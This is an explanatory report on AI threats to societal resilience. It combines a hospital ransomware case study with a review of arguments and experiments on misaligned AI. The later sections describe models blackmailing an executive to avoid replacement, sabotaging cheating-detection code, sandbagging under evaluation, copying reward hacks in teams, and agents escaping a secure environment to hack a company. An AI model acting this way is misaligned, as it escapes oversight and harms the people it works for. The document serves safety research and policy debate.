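# Threats to a Resilient Society from Advanced AI: Misalignment, Loss of Control, Cyberattack, Biological Misuse and Fraud

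## The main threats and what resilience means

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause large-scale harm to a society in two broad ways. AI systems may act against the intentions of the people who build and use them, which researchers call misalignment. People may also misuse the systems to attack, defraud or manipulate others. Both concerns arise from general-purpose systems, in which a single model (a program produced by training on large amounts of data) can write computer code, answer biology questions and hold a conversation. Many of these systems now work as AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction.

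Developers use safeguards to try to stop AI systems from causing or assisting harm. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request, or the company may monitor use and close accounts. These safeguards have gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, concludes from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone is not enough, and makes "societal resilience" a research field of its own. Resilience is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A hospital is resilient if it keeps treating patients after its computers fail, whatever caused the failure.

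### From an AI system to a harm

A pathway is a chain of causes that leads from an AI system, through an action and an exposed institution, to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. For example, if a criminal uses a model to help break into an arms manufacturer's computers, the break-in is the initial harm. The wider effect comes later, when a foreign state buys the stolen designs and builds the weapon.

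A society can intervene at every step of the chain, starting with limits on what developers build and release. For later steps, Bernardi and colleagues distinguish avoidance (making the harmful use harder or costlier), defence (making it fail) and remedy (limiting the damage afterwards). They argue for more work on these later steps because limits on development and release also block good uses, and become harder to enforce as capable models get cheaper to build.

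With misalignment, the threat comes from the AI system itself. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, but they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis for governments that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes two ways training can go wrong. First, the goal a developer specifies may be a poor stand-in for the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, a model may draw the wrong lesson from its examples. One agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A common symptom of these failures is reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in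 a way its designers did not intend.

The damage a misaligned AI system can do depends on where it is deployed. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A misaligned customer-service chatbot may only give bad answers, but an agent with broad access to a cloud-computing account has many more options and might expose a power grid, a bank or the AI company itself to harm. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Smaller breaches already occur. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that in July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

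Cyberattacks usually come from criminals seeking money or states seeking secrets. AI makes attackers faster and more skilled because it can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. Any institution that relies on networked computers is exposed, and the harm ranges from stolen records to a hospital unable to operate. Defenders can use the same skill to find weaknesses and repair them before attackers find them. Casper and Mindermann report that new models raised the number of real weaknesses discovered in some critical software by over 1,000%. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on whether attackers or defenders act on the discoveries sooner, and on how quickly the owners of old systems install repairs. Researchers call the relative advantage that a technology gives to attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side AI favours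 in cybersecurity.

In biology, the main worry is that a person or small group who wants to start an outbreak but lacks the training could get the missing expertise from AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and public-health services have to notice an outbreak and contain it. If these defences fail, the result could be a pandemic. The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's performance compared with other resources, such as a search engine. A model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge and still give little uplift if the hard part is obtaining and handling materials. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say how much these material obstacles still hold people back. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices.

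Those safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can then no longer monitor or recall it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that lag persists, safeguards on a dangerous ability in a closed model give about a year of protection at most before a model with a comparable ability is free to download.

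Fraud is the most ordinary of the pathways. Criminals use AI to produce convincing messages, voices and images, and a small group can now target many victims at once. Households are the most exposed, followed by banks and firms that pay invoices. Each loss is small compared with the damage from an epidemic or a blackout. Investigators have documented many cases, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

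Adversarial misuse means misuse by organised hostile actors such as states and criminal groups, so it overlaps with cyberattack, biological misuse and fraud. It also includes some threats outside those pathways. A state may use AI to mass-produce propaganda, which puts voters and news media at risk and may lead to a disputed election. An attacker may also misdirect an AI system that someone else relies on, for example by making a company's own agent leak its files, in which case the victim's AI supplies the capability.

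### One catastrophe or many small losses

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law regulating developers of the most advanced models, defines a risk as catastrophic if, in a single incident, a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property losses. The law also lists the kinds of conduct that qualify, including expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons.

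The exact figures are a convention, but the restriction to a single incident matters. If AI-enabled fraud cost a million households $1,000 each, the total would be $1 billion, level with the law's threshold, yet no household's case would come close to it. Such losses are also large-scale harm, but they place different demands on institutions. After a blackout or an outbreak, everybody knows that something has happened, and the question is whether the emergency services can cope. A million separate frauds may never be recognised as one event unless police forces and banks record them in a way that lets somebody add them up.

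### The four functions in one hospital

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by what they do. Resistance acts before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock. Recovery restores normal operation, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. A single measure can do several of these things.

Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Hadera, Israel, needed all four in the autumn of 2021. The general hospital has 546 beds and about 3,000 staff, serves around 500,000 people, and had almost entirely stopped using paper. On October 13 an unknown group attacked it with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data so that the attackers can demand payment. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024), who were members of the hospital's staff, describe the attack in *When all computers shut down*.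 It came before the current generation of AI models, but a ward without computers needs the same things whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code.

Resistance failed when the software got past the hospital's protection tools. Staff could not log in to anything and had no list of the patients on their own wards. Earlier preparation did help, because the hospital had trained regularly for emergencies, including a total computer shutdown.

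The hospital absorbed the shock by doing less and working by hand. Ambulance crews took patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere when they could. The hospital halted elective surgery until it was sure that ventilators, monitors and operating rooms were sound. Staff labelled blood samples by hand and reported the results by telephone, and two midwives verified each newborn's identity. Senior doctors moved to front-line care to judge whether each test or transfusion was worth the extra risk of a mix-up. Over the following weeks, the hospital performed an average of 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019, and filled 64% of its beds instead of 83%. The numbers of births and heart catheterisations showed no statistically significant change.

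Recovery began on the first day, when doctors could use laptops on a mobile connection to read patients' histories in a national record system. Engineers built a new network, separate from the internet, and checked each database before anyone used it. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack and the archive of scans in the second. Electronic patient records, which had survived in backups, came back in the fourth week, and e-mail came back only after eight weeks. By then, emergency admissions to surgery were still below their usual level.

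To adapt, the hospital replaced its passwords, removed unneeded permissions and added layers of security. Abbou and colleagues also drew up a checklist for others, which includes blank paper forms in every department, spare laptops, a way to reach staff without using the hospital's servers, and drills for working without computers. Their study covers only one hospital, and they were describing their own response. It counts visits, admissions and operations, so we cannot tell from it whether patients were harmed.

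Patients turned away from one hospital add to the load on others nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* compares two working emergency departments before and during an attack on four nearby hospitals. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. A hospital that copes with an attack by diverting patients shifts the strain to its neighbours, so resilience has to be measured across the region as well as at each hospital.

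Slow recovery is still a problem. AnMed, a health system based in South Carolina, closed 83 facilities after a cyberattack on July 26, 2026. Emergency care stayed open throughout, but ten facilities were still shut ten days later (Hughes, 2026, *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*). These hospitals could also rely on working institutions around them, which a society might lack in a severe pandemic or after a loss of control over AI. Researchers disagree about how much resilience can help in such cases.

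### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers rely on different kinds of evidence for these threats. Hillel Yaffe's staff could study the records left by the attack there, but there has been no AI-enabled pandemic to study.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | How a harm could come about, and on which assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold for real systems |
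| Laboratory experiment | How a system behaves under conditions the researchers set | How often it behaves that way in ordinary use |
| Capability test | What an AI system can do on set tasks | What people achieve with it |
| Trial with people | How much uplift AI gives the participants | What a determined group would manage over months |
| Incident investigation | What happened in one case, and which protections failed | How common such cases are |
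| Crime record | How many cases and losses victims reported | Unreported cases, and often whether AI made the difference |
| Forecast | What informed people expect, and how far they disagree | Whether they are right, until the date arrives |

Capability tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model that does well on set questions may be much less useful in real work, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Some models also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise when they are being tested, and this may change how they behave. In some experiments, models scored below their usual level after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

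There is also more evidence about some threats than others. Cyberattacks and frauds leave victims, computer logs and police reports. Most of the evidence on loss of control comes from arguments, laboratory work and forecasts. The lack of past cases makes any estimate of the size of this danger much less certain, but it does not mean the danger is small.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is complete, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but reliable knowledge of its effects arrives slowly. If a government acts early, it may impose measures that are useless or harmful and hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive data, it leaves people exposed in the meantime. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, also warns in its *Preliminary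 Report* that governments that hold off until they have clear evidence may miss their chance to act.

Societies had more time to adapt to earlier technologies. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, points out that protection against fire took millennia to develop and protection against electricity took decades, through insulated wires, breakers, testing bodies and safety codes. The essay presents the OpenAI Foundation's grant programme, so it is partly a pitch, but the comparison is fair. People learned about electricity largely from fires and electrocutions, and they can't rely on learning that way where a single accident would be intolerable.

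The dilemma is milder for some measures than for others. Offline backups and paper forms protect a hospital against ordinary criminals now, so money spent on them is not wasted if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model is a bigger gamble, because its value depends much more on whether the fear behind it is justified.

Summaries of the evidence also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, using evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that cases of agents violating their instructions were accumulating. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems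 can finish had been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year.

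## The argument that AI systems could escape human control

AI agents now work for longer without anyone checking each step. The best-known argument for why they might act against the people running them predates today's models. Computer scientists and philosophers argued that training may leave a system with a goal its developers did not choose, and that a capable system with almost any goal has some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Laboratory experiments now test parts of this argument, but not its conclusion that people could permanently lose control.

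### How training could lead to loss of control

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, a program or a person scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score, or reward, is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system whose developers wanted it to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top face when it let go, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

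A system trained with a well-chosen reward can still learn the wrong goal, because several goals can earn the same score in training. Researchers say that a system has a goal when its actions reliably tend towards some result, even in new circumstances. The agent that went to the coin's old spot had learned the wrong goal, but it did no harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much more capable system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It would give everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

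Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals, an idea that Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In an example that Gallow discusses in *Instrumental Divergence*, a system's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people might switch it off, so it has a reason to take resources and remove the people. Bostrom also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If so, becoming more capable would not by itself make a system kinder.

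Testing a system before release and retraining it if it misbehaves might not work, because a system that understood its training might behave well only during tests. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. Such a system would have a goal that reaches beyond the end of training, and would predict that misbehaving would lead developers to change that goal or cancel the release. Good behaviour would then be the best strategy for almost any long-term goal, and behavioural tests could not distinguish this system from an honest one.

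In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) treats deception as possible but dependent on fairly specific conditions. The system has to care about its release, gain enough from it, and fool people who are watching for deception. Bengio and colleagues report that one ingredient, evaluation awareness, has become more common. Philosophers disagree about another, the motive to protect a goal from change. Gallow finds some support for it, whereas Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

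If the argument is right, a power-seeking AI system would differ from other dangerous technologies because it would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, as Carlsmith puts it, but it is not trying to spread. A power-seeking system might also go on behaving well for years after its release, until a bid for power was worth the risk.

### A theorem about staying switched on

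*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of part of the claim that Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words. It models the world as a finite set of states. Actions move the agent from one state to another, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The theorem compares optimal policies across different ways of assigning rewards to the states.

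In their small example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One exit leads to "off", a state the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with one state where the agent can stay for good, and the right exit leads to a room with two, so there are four places to stay, counting "off".

Suppose only the long-run average reward counts, and any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way. Each of the four places gets the highest of their four rewards equally often, so "off" is the best of the four in a quarter of the shuffles. (The agent can also move back and forth between two states on the left, which can only lower the share for "off".) In the other three-quarters, the best policy avoids shutdown, even though nobody assigned a value to survival. Staying on is usually better because it leaves more outcomes within reach. Turner and colleagues proved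 that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding "off", and Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

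Here s is the state, R(s) is its reward, and V\* is the total reward that the best policy earns starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count, and E means the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot affect its current state. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

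If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The two states on the right where the agent can stay each have a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of the two, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

In larger environments, survival can be the best choice under a much larger share of reward functions. A Pac-Man player who dies immediately sees only the "game over" screen, while one who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

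The proof applies to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Real systems rarely learn optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They do conjecture that optimal agents with a long time horizon would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This conjecture is much stronger than the theorem, since an agent could resist shutdown without trying to take over anything.

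### Random goals and trained goals

The theorem counts every permutation of the rewards equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad makes this point with a moral example. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, the person would prefer robbery. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most of the possible shuffles would favour a crime. This tells us nothing about how likely the person was to become a criminal, because people don't acquire their values by having them shuffled. AI systems don't acquire their goals that way in training either, so the share of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown is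 a poor estimate of the share of trained systems that would do so.

Thorstad also uses the theorem to argue against the conclusion drawn from it. He replaces "off" with a large closed network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most shuffles favour entering it for good. Either developers have an easy way to make an agent harmless, or a capable agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states does not predict its behaviour.

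A similar dispute concerns scheming. Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), includes a counting argument that training may be more likely to produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, but a system that is not scheming needs a benign one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks overfit, meaning that they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. Far more mathematical functions fit only the training examples than fit new ones too. In practice, networks often handle new examples well, because training strongly favours some functions over others.

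Defenders of the counting argument reply that engineers worked hard to find methods that avoid overfitting, and that nobody has yet shown they have an equally good method against scheming. They also offer a weaker version of the argument, in which many kinds of goal would make scheming worthwhile, so the possibility deserves some weight until there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. Other arguments do not count goals at all. For example, a system might pick up a long-term goal early in training and only later understand its situation well enough to protect that goal. I think Belrose and Pope succeed against the strict version, which requires every goal to be about equally likely. Their objection does not defeat the weaker versions, but those provide no estimate of how likely scheming is.

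Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals would be random, but still finds the conclusion too strong. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desire function gives every possible world a number for how much she wants it. He draws this function at random, gives Sia a decision with n options, and asks whether any option has a better than 1 in n chance of being her choice. He finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her desires, and options that give her more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources as such.

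Gallow argues in part that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and may fail. If Sia's only goal were to bring you milk as soon as possible, inventing new technology first would delay the milk.

Critics answered that Gallow was wrong to compare individual plans. If ten plans are equally likely to be the best and nine of them begin by acquiring resources, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way, even though no single plan has an advantage. Gallow replied that Sia's behaviour depends on whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or decides again at each step, and was not confident about what random desires would lead to in the critics' example. Whether random desires favour acquiring resources therefore depends on how real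 decisions branch, which is hard to work out in the abstract.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not predict much, because we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which include the systems that people worry about most.

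An AI system could want some power without wanting enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that nearly everyone wants money but few people rob banks, because they also care about others and about the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to value human control so little that it would sacrifice that control for its other goals. Thorstad doubts that training would produce this in systems that understand human values. When he gave the model GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

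The refusal shows that the model understood the instruction better than Russell's imagined system did. But a deceptively aligned system would give the same answer, and a system can understand a moral rule without acting on it. To find out which goals guide a model's actions, researchers need to watch what it does when it has something to gain.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

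| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
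| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the probability that safe systems will be difficult to build below 50% because developers have decades to improve their methods, can limit what a system has access to, and would probably discover many problems in testing. He also doubts that large-scale damage would necessarily end in human disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far from the end of human control. Before that point, governments could ban some systems and companies could recall others, much as countries such as the US made large cutbacks in nuclear power after nuclear accidents. These responses might fail if AI improved very fast, or if cautious developers lost business to reckless ones.

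The figures are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Raising the probability that safe systems are difficult to build from 40% to 80% gives a total of 10.3%. A reader who thinks today's agents are already enough to establish the first two claims could set both to 100%, for a total of 9.9%. A reader convinced by Thorstad might cut the chance of highly damaging power-seeking from 65% to 10%, for a total of 0.8%. Resilience matters most for the step from large-scale damage to disempowerment. If better emergency measures halved the probability of that step to 20%, the total would fall to 2.6%.

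In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but did not break the new figure down by premise. For the original estimate, low and high guesses for the six premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood.

The form of the calculation may also affect the answer. People are often reluctant to call any claim nearly certain, so multiplying the probabilities of many premises can give too low a result. Carlsmith checked this with a shorter version, using 65% for feasibility, 35% for the difficulty of building safe systems and 20% for catastrophe, which gives 4.6%. The two versions agree, which is reassuring, but he chose both sets of numbers, the second with the first result in mind. Other routes to catastrophe would add to the total. On the other hand, Carlsmith notes that the people he discusses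 these questions with most are heavily selected for being worried about them. Surveys of experts draw on more people, but they also lack past cases to judge from.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI system scheming or seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to function. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears. The objections from Gallow, Thorstad, and Belrose and Pope do not address this argument, because it would apply even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

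Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy, where about 60% of US output had gone to pay for labour for over a century and consumer spending made up around 70% of output. People therefore made most goods and decided what was worth making. When AI becomes better and cheaper than human staff, a company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to a rival that does not. Workers and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that a machine may soon replace. Losing those skills could damage resilience well before the economy is fully automated. The Israeli hospital that went back to paper in 2021 could do so because its staff still knew how to run a ward by hand.

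States have educated their citizens and given them political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used AI to run its services would need its citizens much less. Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

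The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities.

Voters who noticed this process could try to stop it, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, so each time voters lost influence, the next loss would be harder to prevent. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

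*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing while human influence declines. This is a weak point in their argument, because chip factories and power grids depend on working states and markets. If those institutions decayed badly enough, AI progress might stall too, which would interrupt the process, though perhaps only after a great deal of damage. Relative disempowerment avoids this problem because the economy keeps growing, and I find it the more plausible of the two.

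### Yudkowsky and Soares against Amodei

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long written about AI risk, expect catastrophe unless AI development changes course. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by their critics, they argue that AI systems trained with anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

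Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals, because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions that training can correct, whereas a system with the wrong goal may score perfectly on every training task, leaving no errors to correct.

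The critics object that nobody can test the thesis, because a well-behaved model may simply be too weak to cause a catastrophe or may be hiding its goals. This is a fair objection to a forecast made with such confidence. The forecast could still be true, but confidence in it has to rest on the argument alone, and the argument has the gaps that Gallow, Thorstad, and Belrose and Pope identified.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers the risk real but avoidable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported on his January 26 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Amodei warns that people are about to gain almost unimaginable power and that our institutions may not be ready for it. But he rejects the claim that misaligned AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He thinks people who make this claim mistake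 a vague argument about incentives for proof, and wrongly assume that an AI system must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found its models to be psychologically much more complicated than that. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

Critics of the essay reply that current models may lack this focus only because they are not yet very powerful. Even if one company builds a capable system that does not seek power, a competitor might build a stronger one that does. Amodei says a substantial slowdown is unworkable because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. Critics call this another confident prediction about something unprecedented, like those he criticises. His company sells AI, so he also has a commercial interest in whether development slows.

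The debate has become more heated since several AI executives endorsed slowing development for safety reasons, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Other researchers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue for policies built around resilience. In Carlsmith's table, Yudkowsky and Soares would put the probability that safe systems are hard to build close to 100%, and Amodei would put it much lower. Carlsmith's 40% was partly a guess about what testing would reveal, and researchers can now run some of those tests.

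## Laboratory experiments on misaligned behaviour

Researchers build situations in which a model can gain something by misbehaving, and count how often it does so. They give the model a goal and add a conflict, such as a rule that blocks the goal or news that someone plans to switch the model off. They also give it a way to misbehave, such as access to somebody's e-mail. A model may respond differently each time, so they repeat the scenario dozens or hundreds of times and report the share of runs in which it misbehaved. Then they change one detail and run the scenario again to find out what the behaviour depends on.

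These rates have a margin of error. A model that misbehaves in none of 84 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%, which would matter to a company that gave it thousands of tasks a day. High rates can overstate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because researchers often design scenarios to provoke the behaviour.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several developers as e-mail agents at fictional companies. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The company's e-mails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had a different goal. The model could send messages without approval.

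Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair for blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the team removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. In another scenario, an outsider who seemed to share the model's goal asked for confidential documents, and every model leaked them in at least some runs. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

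The team had deliberately closed off milder options, so the 96% rate doesn't measure how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real executive. The team knew of no such case in actual use. The comparison with the harmless version is more informative because it shows that the models were responding to the conflict rather than sending threats at random.

It is less clear why they responded this way. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a system resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. But some models still blackmailed the executive when they read in the e-mails that the replacement would share their goal. They may have been following a familiar story about a machine that fights to survive, which would be just as bad for the executive but might need a different remedy.

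### Bad habits that spread to other tasks

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a small set that the team had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set, which the team had fixed in writing before seeing any results, the rate was about 6%.

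The team also trained a model on similar code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a class. That model did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. The apparent intent to harm the user seems to have mattered.

Reward hacking can arise in ordinary training, whereas no developer would knowingly train a product on hidden security flaws. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic paper of November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were open to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also showed more of other kinds of misbehaviour in tests. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.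 Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a company that tested it only in conversation could have missed the problem.

One remedy was to add a single line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A weblog post, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), quotes the team's explanation that the model had learned from its original training data to associate cheating with misalignment, and that the added line broke this association. The blogger objects that if developers have to rely on rewording instructions, they have no fix. This is a little unfair, since the line changes what the model learns and does not have to restrain it afterwards, though it does not stop the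 cheating.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents to test whether cheating can spread between agents. Each agent was a separate session of a model and received a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test, and the rules forbade the agent from fitting its program to the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the fault.

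Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, and then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission labelled as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer measure of a teammate's influence. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%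 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid's main explanation is that agents take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed. This fits another result, in which a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But this explanation cannot account for agents copying rejected cheats. They were probably also copying a method that worked, since even a rejected cheat can show an agent how to pass a test that every honest program fails.

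Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept only work that has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents should be able to get an acceptance reversed.

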